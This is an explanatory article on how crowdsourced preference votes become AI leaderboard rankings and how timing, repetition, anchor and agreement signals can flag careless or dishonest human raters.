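# Detecting low-effort and dishonest raters in crowdsourced preference data

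## How preference votes become a ranking, and how bad votes get in

Crowdsourced preference data consists of votes in which people compare two outputs, such as two chatbot answers or two generated videos, and say which is better. AI developers use these votes to train and rank models. The voters, called raters, may be paid workers on a crowdsourcing platform or unpaid visitors to a public website. Some raters are low-effort, meaning they vote without properly reading, viewing or hearing both outputs. Others are dishonest, meaning they knowingly submit votes that don't reflect their judgement of quality, either for money or to change a ranking. Both are hard to detect because a preference has no correct answer to check it against.

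Public sites that collect votes and use them to rank models are called arenas. The best known opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a project of the academic group LMSYS, and a company now runs it under the name Arena. By January 2024 it had collected about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, *Chatbot Arena*, 2024).

### From one vote to a score

A rater on Arena types their own question, and the site picks two models and shows their answers side by side, without names. The rater may or may not read the answers, can continue the conversation for a few turns, and then presses one of four buttons: first better, second better, tie, or both bad. The models' names appear after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast after the names appear do not count, and the site draws a new pair of models after every vote. Under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven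 LLM Evaluation*, new and leading models come up more often than the rest, and a model needs at least 1,000 votes to appear on the leaderboard.

Arena excludes some votes from its ranking. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* describes two prompt-based filters in a July 2025 entry. One thins out frequently repeated prompts, which removes around 10% of all votes. The other removes conversations in which the rater tried to get a model to reveal its identity, which account for less than 4%. In September 2025, Arena added a filter that removes raters whose voting patterns are statistically anomalous.

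The surviving votes go into a Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 for paired comparisons. It gives each AI model *i* a single strength, ξᵢ, and assumes that

P(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + e^(ξⱼ − ξᵢ))

Only the difference between two strengths matters, so adding the same number to all of them changes nothing. A program then searches for the strengths that make the actual votes most probable. In the 2023 version, a tie counted as half a win and half a loss. The program also gives less weight to votes from common pairings so that they do not dominate the result.

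Chatbot Arena began with a different method, the Elo system from chess, which adjusts two ratings after every game and makes recent games count more. That makes sense for chess players, who improve, but a language model with fixed weights does not, as LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) pointed out when announcing the switch. The site also has the full history of votes, so it can fit them all at once. The order of votes doesn't affect a single fit, so a burst of junk votes from this morning counts no more than the same burst from last month.

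The published numbers still look like chess ratings. To get them, multiply each strength by 400/ln 10 (about 174) and add a constant that puts the scores around a thousand or more. On that scale the formula becomes

P(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rⱼ − Rᵢ)/400))

where R is the published score, and a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. Take two models from the December 2023 table: GPT-4-Turbo at 1217 and the older GPT-4-0613 at 1153. The gap is 64 points, and 64/400 is 0.16. Ten to the power of −0.16 is about 0.69, and 1/1.69 is 0.59. So the formula predicts that GPT-4-Turbo wins 59 votes out of 100 against its predecessor.

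Gaps at the top are now much smaller than that. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese news report on the leaderboard, lists the two leading text models at 1527 and 1520 for the week of 16 to 22 November 2026. A seven-point lead predicts 51 wins in 100 for the higher-rated model. Only two points separated seventh place from tenth.

### Confidence intervals and ranks

A different batch of raters on a different day would have produced slightly different scores. A confidence interval is a range around a score that reflects this chance variation. The most intuitive way to compute one is the bootstrap, which draws *n* votes at random from the *n* collected, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some votes turn up two or three times and others not at all. The scores are then fitted to this new sample, and the whole process is repeated about a thousand times. Removing the lowest 2.5% and the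 highest 2.5% of a model's scores leaves its 95% interval. Arena used this method until July 2025, when it switched to a formula that gives nearly the same intervals with a fraction of the computing.

Intervals differ a lot in width between models. In the sample output of *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's open-source ranking code, Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 1124 with an interval from 1118 to 1131. Grok 4 scores 1093 with an interval from 1078 to 1108, which is more than twice as wide. Halving an interval's width takes roughly four times as many votes.

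Arena turns the intervals into a rank spread, the best and worst place a model could plausibly hold. The best place is one plus the number of models whose entire interval lies above its own. The worst is one plus the number of other models whose interval reaches above its lower end. In the sample output, an early preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro comes second, with an interval from 1082 to 1114. Of the other nine models listed, one has an interval entirely above that range and five, including that one, have intervals that reach above 1082, so the preview could be anywhere from second to sixth among the ten.

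The interval doesn't account for errors that more votes would not fix. If a tenth of the votes are random, about a tenth of every bootstrap sample is random too, and the result is a narrow interval around a distorted score. The distortion can be large enough to change the ranking. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) gave random labels to 10% of the votes in a public Chatbot Arena dataset, and two of the three models they tracked moved five places.

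### What each kind of bad rater leaves in the data

A random clicker votes without regard to the responses. This rater uses the left and right buttons about equally, so their button use looks normal, but over many votes they vote for the weaker model as often as the stronger one. Random clickers tend to be fast because their choices don't depend on the responses, but they can also be slow.

If the site places the two models left and right at random, a rater who always presses "left" tells us no more about quality than a coin toss, but a run of forty identical presses is far easier to spot. A milder form of position preference, the tendency to choose the first or second output regardless of quality, appears even in crowds that nobody would accuse of cheating. In spring 2026 Arena began turning 10% of its one-model chat sessions into comparisons, and found that votes from these sessions favored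 the model on the left. It added a term to the Bradley–Terry fit to correct for this. Arena gives no cause, but one plausible explanation is that these people had come to chat and had little interest in judging anything.

Raters who let the video play to the end, or scroll to the bottom of both answers, without paying attention are harder to catch. Their timing looks normal and they vary which button they press. Their votes are close to random, or follow something superficial such as which answer is longer. Only a check on the content of the votes has a chance of catching them.

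Some raters favour one model. They may vote sensibly on most pairs but back their favourite whenever they recognise it. Few of their votes are bad, but the bad ones all favour the same model, whereas random votes blur the differences between models in general. Even a small number of partisan votes is therefore worth worrying about.

An automated account can imitate any of these people. A crude one can usually be recognized by its volume and regularity, such as the same prompt repeated many times, votes at even intervals, or activity around the clock. Chiang and colleagues searched by hand for anomalous users and picked out 25 whose input was highly repetitive or meaningless, such as typing "hi" a hundred times. It is unclear whether programs or bored people were behind those accounts, but the effect on the ranking is the same.

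The contamination share, written ε, is the fraction of all votes that comes from low-effort or dishonest raters. Zhao and colleagues knew of no study of how an average visitor to an open platform behaves, so they concluded that they could not estimate even the part of ε that comes from careless raters.

### Paid workers and unpaid visitors

Money explains much of the bad work on paid platforms. Eickhoff and de Vries (2012), in *Increasing cheat robustness of crowdsourcing tasks*, paid two US cents for each judgement on whether a web page suited a search query. At that rate a worker's income depends on speed, and workers can go fastest by not reading the page. They distinguished workers motivated by money from those motivated by entertainment, and expected more of the cheats to be in the first group. They also sorted bad workers into three types: incapable workers cannot do the task, malicious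 ones give wrong answers on purpose, and distracted ones do not pay full attention. They classed money-driven cheats as distracted, since these workers could answer correctly but are in too much of a hurry.

Paying raters more may not prevent bad votes. Eickhoff and de Vries cite image-labelling experiments from 2008 in which higher pay improved the work up to a point. Beyond that, it attracted more cheats and quality fell.

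Unpaid visitors to an arena earn nothing from their votes, whether they click quickly or carefully. They come for free access to models that would otherwise cost money, and voting is a by-product. Zhao and colleagues call the resulting votes apathetic, and indifference does seem to be the typical problem. The site also has less control over them than an employer has over paid raters. An employer can withhold payment or insist on test questions, but a visitor who finds test questions tiresome can leave.

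Some people may want a particular model to win a public ranking, a motive mostly absent from private labelling jobs. Developers cite their arena positions when they release models, and fans have favourites.

### Why an ordinary vote has no right answer

Marking each vote right or wrong and removing the raters with low marks won't work, because the raters make up their own questions and nobody has written down correct answers. Two honest raters can also want different things from a reply, for example if one wants it short and the other wants it thorough.

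Honest raters often vote for the weaker model. If GPT-4-Turbo wins 59 votes in 100, as in the earlier example of a 64-point gap, the weaker model gets the other 41 even if every rater is honest. A vote for the weaker model is therefore little evidence that a rater is voting at random. A random rater casts such a vote 50% of the time and an honest rater 41% of the time, so if there was a 10% chance that the rater was voting at random, this vote raises it to only 12%.

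At this gap, it takes about 180 votes, on average, before a coin-tosser's record is twenty times as probable under coin-tossing as under honest voting. Most visitors never cast that many; the 2024 figures average fewer than three votes per user. On a pair that honest raters split 90 to 10, about six votes are enough. Easy pairs are therefore far more useful than close ones for checking raters, but a ranking of strong models mostly produces close pairs.

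The best-known attempt to check arena votes against expert judgments dates from the early days of Chatbot Arena. Chiang and colleagues randomly sampled 160 battles between GPT-4-Turbo and a clearly weaker model, either Llama-2-13B or GPT-3.5-Turbo. Berkeley graduate students, serving as the experts, judged the same answers without seeing which model wrote them. They checked facts with a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each battle.

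| Pairing | Crowd and first expert | Crowd and second expert | The two experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo against Llama-2-13B | 72.8% | 77.8% | 89.8% |
| GPT-4-Turbo against GPT-3.5-Turbo | 73.8% | 83.1% | 79.4% |

The crowd agreed with an expert 72 to 83% of the time, and the two experts agreed with each other 79 to 90% of the time. Chiang and colleagues attributed the disagreement between experts mostly to prompts with no true answer, where either reply could be defended. They attributed most of the remaining gap, five to ten points, to crowd raters who made mistakes or missed factual errors. That is reasonable, but agreement rates can't be used to tell whether a rater read both answers and missed an error or read neither. In the second pairing, the crowd agreed with one expert more often than the other expert did.

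It was also a fairly easy test. The models were far apart (the experts preferred GPT-4-Turbo in 82 to 89% of battles), and people agree more easily when one answer is plainly better. We can infer little from this 2024 result about two models seven points apart.

Careful people can fail to agree at all on open-ended questions. Zhao and colleagues recruited four computer science undergraduates, gave them unlimited time, and had them rate answers to questions such as how to improve the education system. The students scored separate aspects, such as reasoning and writing style, which should be easier than giving one overall verdict. On a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 100 means perfect agreement, no result was above 28, and several were below zero. With agreement this low, it would have been hard to tell from the results if one of the four had been clicking at random.

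### Four signals, and what to drop

Since single votes reveal so little, filters rely on indirect evidence. There are four main signals:

- **Time:** a vote may come too soon for anyone to have read, watched or heard both outputs.
- **Repetition:** a rater may press one button far more often than chance and quality would explain.
- **Anchors:** the organiser can mix in anchor items, pairs with a clear quality difference and therefore a known answer, and count the failures.
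- **Agreement:** a rater's votes may fit badly with everyone else's on the same models.

A filter flags votes and raters that look suspect. A false flag is a flag on an honest vote or rater, and a miss is a bad vote or rater that the filter doesn't flag.

Flagging a rater can remove far more data than flagging a single vote. Analysts can remove an impossibly fast vote on its own, so a false flag loses only one data point. Repetition and agreement can only be measured across many votes, so flags based on them usually remove everything the rater submitted. Suppose a partisan rater has cast 200 votes, and their favourite appeared in 15 of them. Dropping the rater removes 15 bad votes and 185 good ones.

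Eickhoff and de Vries had workers judge pages in sets of ten. One page in each set was not in English, and the worker had to identify it. Anyone who missed it, or who disagreed with the majority on at least half the questions, counted as a cheater for that set only. Eickhoff and de Vries argued that a permanent label would mark someone as a cheater for a single slip, even if the rest of their work was valuable. They could be lenient because they wanted to measure how many cheaters a task attracts and did not plan to ban anyone.

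Dropping a rater also assumes that the organiser can tell who the rater is. Chiang and colleagues identified raters by IP address, but a whole office can share one address, and one person can use several. A paid account may not identify one person either. In a survey by Eickhoff and de Vries, individual worker accounts submitted contradictory personal details, and the researchers suspected that several people in one office were sharing a login.

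## Flagging votes that come too fast

Time is the easiest of the four signals to collect. The site records when the answers appear and when the rater votes. A vote cast two seconds after two long answers appear is suspect even if the rater never votes again. But few people outside the sites can run this check, because the standard preference datasets for language models do not include response times (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026, *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*).

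### What the clock measures

A response time ends when the rater votes, but it can be counted from several starting points. Suppose the first words appear 4 seconds after a rater submits a question, the slower model finishes writing at 34 seconds, and the rater votes at 40 seconds. The response time is 40 seconds if counted from the question, 36 from the first words, and 6 from the end of the slower answer. The 6-second figure would suggest that the rater barely looked at the answers, even though they had already had 30 seconds to read as the text appeared.

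The figures differ so much because chatbots stream their answers, showing each word as the model produces it, and people read along. A rater can't have been reading for longer than the time since the first word appeared, so a filter for impossibly fast votes should use that time. The wait before the first word, which can be long if the model reasons silently or searches the web first, shouldn't count because the rater has nothing to read yet.

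Conversations with several turns need a timing record for each turn. The rater may have read two or three pairs of answers before the last pair appears, and a timer that restarts with each turn leaves out that earlier reading. A timer that runs from the first answer to the vote includes the minutes the rater spent typing follow-up questions. Adding up the periods from the first word of each answer to the first keystroke of the next question gives a better estimate of reading time.

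Hui and Berberich (2017), in *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing*, timed reading and judging separately. They paid workers on the platform CrowdFlower to say which of two web pages better suited a search query. Workers had to click a button to see the answer options, and the study recorded when they started reading, clicked the button and made their choice. When workers had to pick a winner, the median total time was 25.3 seconds, but the median time from click to choice was only 1.4 seconds. Timing only from the click would have made almost all of them look careless, even though they had to get at least 70% of the test questions right to stay in the job.

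A long time spent on a vote doesn't prove that the rater read the responses, since they may have answered the phone or left the page open over lunch. A few such cases can raise the average, which is one reason to use the median for typical times. The average in Hui and Berberich's data was 34.2 seconds, about a third above the median.

Raters who work in several windows at once also look slow. A rater might open ten windows, ask a question in each, wait two minutes and then vote in all ten within 20 seconds. The site records roughly two minutes for each vote, but the whole batch took 140 seconds, so the rater spent at most 14 seconds per vote on average. The site can catch this by comparing the time a batch of votes should have needed with the time that passed. To do so, it has to recognise the same person in every window, which it can't always do.

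### Ways to set a minimum time

The simplest filter uses a fixed number of seconds. With *t* for the response time and *c* for the minimum, it flags a vote if

*t* < *c*

A site might set *c* at five seconds. This catches people who press a button as soon as it appears and will rarely flag an honest rater. But raters can easily evade it by waiting six seconds, and it ignores the length of the answers. Five seconds is enough time to read two one-line answers but far too short for two essays.

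A floor based on reading speed allows for length. If the answers have *w*₁ and *w*₂ words and the rater reads *r* words a minute, the filter flags a vote if

*t* < 60 × (*w*₁ + *w*₂) / *r*

The difficulty is choosing *r*. Adults read ordinary English prose silently at around 240 words a minute, and someone skimming might cover 600. For two 250-word answers, the floor is 125 seconds at 240 words a minute and 50 seconds at 600.

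| Time to vote | Speed needed to cover all 500 words | Passes at 240 words a minute | Passes at 600 words a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 3,000 words a minute | No | No |
| 30 seconds | 1,000 words a minute | No | No |
| 60 seconds | 500 words a minute | No | Yes |
| 130 seconds | 231 words a minute | Yes | Yes |

The 60-second rater may have read one answer properly and skimmed the other, or skimmed both for the point that mattered, and many people would call either a fair comparison. The stricter floor also looks unrealistic compared with the 25-second median for two whole web pages. The skimming floor is easier to defend, though even the 30-second rater could be honest if one answer went wrong in its first paragraph.

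For audio and video, playing time takes the place of reading speed. Nobody can follow two voices at once, so the time needed for two audio clips is the sum of their lengths, *d*₁ + *d*₂. Two silent videos can play side by side, and then the longer one sets the limit. If *q* is the share of the material a rater must play, the filters are

audio: *t* < *q* × (*d*₁ + *d*₂)

video side by side: *t* < *q* × max(*d*₁, *d*₂)

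With *q* = 1, two ten-second clips need 20 seconds as audio and 10 as video. A site that lets people play clips at double speed has to halve these figures. Recording when raters press play is better still, since a rater who never started the second clip can't have heard it.

Researchers on educational testing have studied rapid guessing for decades. Students who run out of time or interest answer multiple-choice questions within a few seconds, and they are right about as often as chance predicts. One common rule sets the floor at a tenth of the average time that test takers spend on the question, *m*, with an upper limit of ten seconds:

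*t* < min(0.1 × *m*, 10 seconds)

The rule gives a floor of 3.4 seconds when applied to Hui and Berberich's average of 34.2 seconds. This is much more lenient than the reading floors because the rule is meant to catch only people who did not engage with the question at all. An arena can't use the rule directly, since visitors write their own questions and most pairs appear only once. It would have to group pairs by length or type and use each group's typical time.

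Test researchers can check a time floor by seeing whether answers faster than it are right no more often than guesses. An arena can run a similar check on votes between a very strong and a very weak model. The strong model should win about half of the fastest votes and a growing share of the slower ones. If it already wins 85% of the votes cast in under five seconds, most of those votes are real judgements, and a five-second floor is too high.

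A mixture model finds the boundary from the times themselves. It assumes that the times come from two overlapping groups, fast guesses and real judgements, each with its own distribution. If π is the share of guesses, *g*(*t*) the distribution of their times and *h*(*t*) the distribution for real judgements, then the chance that a vote with time *t* is a guess is

π*g*(*t*) / [π*g*(*t*) + (1 − π)*h*(*t*)]

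A program estimates π and both distributions from the data. Each distribution is usually lognormal, which means that the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve. Suppose real judgements have a median of 25 seconds, with the middle half between about 16 and 38 seconds, which is close to what Hui and Berberich measured. Suppose also that one vote in ten is a guess, and that guesses have a median of 3 seconds, with the middle half between 2 and 4. The probability that a vote is a guess is then 98% at three seconds, 70% at five and 10% at eight. It falls to 50% at a little under six seconds.

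These probabilities let an organiser give a doubtful vote less weight without discarding it. However, the model sorts votes by speed, and the probabilities are reliable only if the fast votes are guesses. If many people honestly decide within four seconds, the model will group their votes with the guesses.

### The reading-time check in RSI Arena

*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a reading-time check when comparing language models trained by ten AI agents, one model per agent. Visitors to a research conference and to a website compared the models in blind pairs. The study counted a vote only if the rater had had time to read both answers, and it dropped every vote from a browser whose votes mostly failed this test.

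In the first stage of the experiment, 1,291 of 1,685 votes (77%) passed the checks. In the second, after the agents had retrained their models, 1,319 of 1,444 (91%) passed. Besides checking reading time, Huang and colleagues excluded the organisers' own votes and removed what they call noisy votes. They do not divide the 394 and 125 rejected votes by reason, so we cannot tell from these numbers how many people voted too fast. They also do not explain why the rejected share fell from 23% to 9%.

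They don't publish the threshold either, whether in seconds or in words a minute, or specify when the clock starts. Both details would matter on this site. In the first stage, one model typically wrote 61 tokens per answer (a token is about three quarters of an English word) and another wrote 269. Reading both answers takes about 62 seconds at 240 words a minute, or 25 seconds at skimming speed. Two of the wordier models wrote 519 and 523 tokens, which take about 195 seconds to read or 78 to skim. A rater who votes after 70 seconds has had time to read the first pair in full but not even to skim the second. The starting point matters because 496 of the 1,291 accepted votes came from comparisons in which the models could search the web before answering, so some raters may have waited a while for the first word.

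Passing a timing check doesn't show that a rater compared the answers carefully. In the first stage, the longer answer won 72% of the accepted votes that had a winner. The longer answers may have been more complete, but raters who wait and then pick the longer text would produce the same pattern.

### Easy comparisons are fast

The main objection to a strict minimum time is that honest raters can vote quickly when the choice is easy. If one answer is in the wrong language, or one video shows a man with three arms, a few seconds are enough. Removing these votes discards clear wins, so close calls make up a larger share of the remaining data.

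The drift-diffusion model is a standard account in psychology of why easy choices are fast. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a simple version. The person first spends a fixed amount of time taking in the two options. Then evidence builds up from zero. It drifts towards the better option at a speed *v*, which reflects how much better that option seems, while random noise pushes it back and forth. The person chooses the first option if the evidence reaches an upper barrier at *a*, or the second if it reaches a lower barrier at −*a*. The response time is the fixed time plus the time the evidence takes to reach a barrier.

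The chance of choosing the first option is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−2*av*))

which is the Bradley–Terry formula with 2*av* in place of the difference in strength. The average decision time, not counting the fixed part, is

(*a*/*v*) × (2*p* − 1)

or simply *a*² when the options are equally good and *v* is zero. Suppose a careful rater takes 20 seconds on average to decide between two equally good answers, once they have taken them in. The formulas then predict these times for easier pairs:

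| Share of votes for the better output | Average decision time |
|---|---|
| 50% | 20.0 seconds |
| 59% | 19.8 seconds |
| 90% | 14.6 seconds |
| 99% | 8.5 seconds |

So the model predicts almost the same decision time for an even pair as for the 59-to-41 pairs typical of a leaderboard, but less than half that time for the clearest pairs. The effect may be larger for long texts, because the model treats the time spent reading the options as fixed, whereas a person comparing two essays can stop reading as soon as one is plainly bad.

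The barrier *a* is how much evidence a rater wants before choosing. On the pair where 90% of votes go to the better output, halving *a* lowers that share to 75% and shortens the average decision from 14.6 seconds to 4.6. This is a reasonable model of a hasty rater, but a fast vote can also come from a clear difference between the outputs, and the time alone doesn't distinguish the two causes. The hasty rater still picks the better output 75% of the time on this pair, so deleting all their votes loses some information.

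A strict floor can distort a ranking that mixes easy and hard pairs, because it removes a larger share of the votes on the easy ones. Suppose every vote is honest, and a strong model wins 95% of votes on half of the questions and 55% on the other half, for an overall rate of 75%. If the floor removes 40% of the votes on the easy questions and 10% on the hard ones, the model's win rate falls to 71%, and its lead on the arena scale shrinks from 191 points to about 156. For one rater and one pair, the drift-diffusion model predicts no distortion on average. Echenique and colleagues note that choice and response time are independent once the drift and the barrier are fixed, so fast votes favour the better output exactly as often as slow ones.

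### Response time as a measure of preference

Some researchers treat a fast choice as more informative than a slow one. Li and colleagues give the example of an online shop where customers skip nearly every product. The skips alone don't show whether a customer is mildly indifferent or strongly dislikes a product, but customers skip faster when the dislike is strong. The researchers' method estimates the strength of a preference by dividing a person's average choice by their average decision time. In simulations based on three sets of real human choices, it found the best option with fewer errors than methods that used choices alone. Decision times helped most when preferences were strong, and a strict minimum time would remove those votes first.

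Later work relaxed some of the assumptions. Sawarni and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, designed a training method that keeps small errors in the timing model from biasing the learned preferences. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) covers AI systems that must adapt to a new kind of user from a few examples. Choices alone can't guarantee that these systems adapt successfully, but choices combined with response times can if several raters share the same preferences.

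Echenique and colleagues apply the idea to anonymous crowds. If 60 people slightly prefer answer A and 40 people strongly prefer answer B, a count of votes favours A even though the average preference may favour B. Response times can reveal the difference in strength, even if each person votes only once. In tests on simulated data and on choices between smaller payments soon and larger ones later, estimates based on choices alone stayed wrong however much data they used, and including response times avoided this problem.

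Careless raters are a serious problem for this approach. Echenique and colleagues assume that everyone has the same barrier, so a very fast vote counts as a very strong preference in their formula. A vote cast in a tenth of the average time for an even pair gets about nine times the weight of one cast in half the average time. Random clicks would cancel out on average but add a lot of noise. A partisan who quickly backs the same model every time would have far more influence than in an ordinary count. Anyone using response times this way therefore needs to remove low-effort votes first, and the obvious tool is a time threshold.

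The evidence from real text comparisons is also weaker than the theory suggests. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) ranks each rater's choices from fastest to slowest and learns from the order. It compares times only within one rater or a similarly uniform group, because people differ so much in their general speed. With simulated response times, the method matched a standard Bradley–Terry model using 61 to 83% of the data. On MultiPref, a real dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared chatbot answers, agreement between raters was a useful signal of preference strength, but response time was not.

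Kaufmann and colleagues suspect that the MultiPref times were too long to be informative because the workers also had to rate the strength of their preference, fill in several categories and write justifications. They may be right, but until someone repeats the test on a plain two-answer task, the evidence linking speed to strength of preference comes mostly from choices that are much quicker to take in than two pages of text. For text, the objection is strongest against floors long enough for a full reading. It is weak against a floor of three or four seconds, because almost no one can take in two long answers in that time, even when one is clearly better.

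### Allowing for the item and the rater

One reply to the objection is to make the floor depend on the pair. Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Labels*, show how an organiser might estimate the expected time. They timed workers from the recruitment site Prolific who had to pick the most positive word from a list and say whether it was positive or negative. For a list of *n* words, the best simple formula was

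expected time = 4.01 + 0.63*n* seconds

which gives 6.5 seconds for four words. An arena could fit the same kind of line with the number of words in both answers in place of *n*. But the length of the list explained only 11% of the variation in the times, and a typical response missed the prediction by more than three seconds. The expected time is therefore much too high to serve as a floor. The organiser has to go well below it, for example to the time that only 1% of raters known to be careful fall short of.

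Martín-Urcelay and colleagues also found no effect of difficulty after controlling for list length. This is not strong evidence against the drift-diffusion model, because they measured difficulty indirectly, by how late in the learning process their program chose the list.

The minimum voting time can also be lower for easy pairs, for example a few seconds when the two models are far apart in the ranking, but it must be the same whichever model wins. If the filter accepts quick votes for the favourite and rejects equally quick votes for the underdog, it biases the results towards what the organiser already believed.

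The other approach is to judge raters by their whole record, since honest raters are quick on only some pairs, while those who never read are quick on nearly all of them. RSI Arena's rule for browsers works this way, and it is quite safe for honest raters who vote often enough. Suppose an honest rater falls below the floor on 20% of votes because those pairs are easy. The chance that more than half of their votes fall below it is 0.6% over ten votes, 10% over three, and 20% for a single vote. Most arena visitors vote too rarely for the rule to protect them, and each mistake discards all of a rater's votes, including the slow ones.

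Comparing each vote with the rater's own usual speed, as Kaufmann and colleagues do, measures strength of preference rather than effort. A person who takes two seconds over every vote is never fast by their own standard, so an organiser also needs an outside standard, which should allow for practice. In *An Analysis of Assessor Behavior in Crowdsourced Preference Judgments*, Zhu and Carterette (2010) had workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk compare 17 pairs of search-result pages and plotted the time each worker took from one pair to the next. Of the 25 workers whose work they accepted, 17 began slowly, sped up as they learned the task and then kept a steady pace. A filter that sets its minimum time from people's first few votes will later flag some of them because they have become faster with practice.

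Six other workers alternated between fast and slow judgements. Zhu and Carterette thought these workers were probably absent-minded at times, not cheating on purpose, but still considered their data questionable. The remaining two workers had an ordinary pattern with a few long pauses, which looked like interruptions. Removing every vote from the six would exclude almost a quarter of the accepted workers because of a suspicion that can't be confirmed from the times alone.

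Zhu and Carterette also looked at eight workers they had rejected for stating a preference between two identical pages. They describe none of the eight as consistently fast. Two became slower towards the end, which no accepted worker did, one alternated between fast and slow, and another had a long interruption. Two had suspicious patterns only in their answers to a separate question about image quality, where one always chose the same rating and the other partly alternated between ratings. The last two looked normal in both their times and their ratings. The pilot study was small, but it suggests that a time filter will miss many careless raters even when it is applied to their full record.

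## Flagging raters who repeat one choice

A rater who waits long enough before each vote can pass any filter on response time and still press the same button every time. To check for this, a site needs a record of who cast each vote and each model's position on the screen. The code editor extension in *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) showed programmers two code suggestions, one above the other, in random order. For each vote, it logged a user ID and which model was on top.

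### Why the order must be random

If a site always put the stronger model on the left, careful raters would press left most of the time. Random placement removes this link between side and quality. Suppose a rater prefers model A to model B on 80% of questions, and A appears on the left half the time. The chance of a vote for the left is

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5

Any other strength of preference gives the same result. An attentive rater should therefore choose each side about half the time, however unequal the models are, and this can be checked without knowing which answer was better.

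Repeatedly choosing the same content is different from repeatedly choosing the same side. In a pilot study by Zhu and Carterette, workers compared search pages with images in different places. Some kept preferring the same image placement, whether the page with it appeared on the left or the right. Zhu and Carterette reasoned that these workers must have made a conscious choice every time.

Random placement evens out only over many votes. In ten pairs, there is about an 11% chance that the better output lands on the same side at least eight times. Uneven placement affected the human results in *PerSo* (2026), a test of AI models' social intelligence in persuasion. The order was random, but the correct answer came second in most of the examples the human raters saw, so their votes for the second option partly reflected good judgement.

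Honest raters can also favour one position. Thomas, Kazai and colleagues (2022) describe a left-side bias among the crowd judges who label search results for Microsoft Bing, and consider it consistent with known human tendencies rather than simple error. Arena found a similar bias in votes from its converted chat sessions. In Copilot Arena, Tab accepts the top suggestion and Shift+Tab accepts the bottom one, which might lead a programmer with no preference to choose the top. An even split is therefore only a first guess at how honest raters choose.

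### Measures of repetition

The simplest measure is the side share, the fraction of a rater's votes that went to one side, leaving out ties and "both bad". The longest run is the largest number of consecutive votes for the same side. The number of switches counts how often a vote goes to the opposite side from the vote before it. Entropy measures how evenly a rater uses the buttons:

*H* = −Σ *p*ₖ log₂ *p*ₖ

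where *p*ₖ is the share of votes for button *k*. A rater who only ever presses one button has an entropy of 0, and a rater who uses two buttons equally has an entropy of 1.

Typical values for five kinds of rater after 80 votes, with no ties, look like this:

| Rater | Left share | Longest run | Entropy | Switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive | about 50% | 6 or 7 | about 1 | about 40 |
| Always presses left | 100% | 80 | 0 | 0 |
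| Alternates left and right | 50% | 1 | 1 | 79 |
| Attentive for 60 votes, then always left | about 63% | 20 or more | about 0.95 | about 30 |
| Random clicker | about 50% | 6 or 7 | about 1 | about 40 |

The share of votes a rater gives to each side is enough to find someone who always presses left, but it is weak at detecting people who give up partway. Ak, Abid and colleagues (2021) allowed for such people when they simulated bad raters in *On Spammer Detection in Crowdsourcing Pairwise Comparison Tasks*, because someone may start honestly and then lose attention. A left share of 63% would hardly stand out in a crowd that leans slightly to one side. A run of 20 votes for the same side would stand out, because a rater who chooses sides evenly has only about a 1 in 17,000 chance of producing one in 80 votes.

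Shorter runs are much more common than people expect. Ba, Mancenido and colleagues (2024), in *Data Quality in Crowdsourcing and Spamming Behavior Detection*, use a formula for the longest run on one given side in *n* evenly split votes, which is roughly

log₂(*n*/2)

For 80 votes, the expected longest run is 5.3, which they round up to 6, with a standard deviation of just under 2. In their simulations, a run of at least 10 indicated a one-button rater. A run that long is a reasonable cause for suspicion, but it is a poor rule for flagging because about 7% of attentive raters would have a run of 10 or more on one side or the other in 80 votes. About 0.2% would have a run of 15. The limit should also rise slowly with the number of votes, since doubling the votes adds only one to the expected longest run.

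With two buttons, entropy adds nothing to the side share, because it can be calculated from it. It is more useful when there are more than two possible answers. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, calculated entropy for 123 people who rated harmful language and 207 who answered a survey about crowd work. The organisers of those projects had already used several kinds of evidence to identify 19 of the first group and 40 of the second as spammers. Most of the spammers had ordinary entropy, but the minority who stood out had very low entropy because they gave nearly the same answer throughout.

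Raters who alternate sides have perfect side shares and entropy, so detecting them requires checking the order of their votes. An attentive rater switches sides about half the time, so the chance of alternating through 20 votes is 1 in 524,288. Two of the 25 workers whom Zhu and Carterette accepted seem to have alternated when rating image quality, a separate question in the same survey. The researchers put the chance of any such regular pattern at less than one in a thousand and concluded that the ratings were invalid.

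More complex patterns, such as left-left-right, need a more general search. In *How Much Spam Can You Take?*, Vuurens, de Vries and Eickhoff looked for recurring sequences of two to five answers. They counted a sequence against a worker only if it contained answers that differed from the estimated correct ones, so accurate workers could produce a regular pattern without penalty. An arena would have to estimate the correct answers from other people's votes, but there are rarely any for a question that a visitor has just made up.

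Ba and colleagues used one method to detect both one-button and alternating raters. For each rater, they calculated how often each answer followed each possible previous answer, then compared the result with the typical pattern for each kind of cheating. They chose cut-offs that would flag 5% of simulated honest raters. With around 80 answers per rater, the method missed 0.4% of simulated one-button raters and 5% of simulated alternating raters.

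They then tried the method on people who had to decide whether two photos showed the same person:

| Group | People | Flagged | Flagged with below-average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk | 160 | 29 | 22 |
| Prolific | 138 | 10 | 5 |
| US airport security officers | 152 | 13 | 4 |

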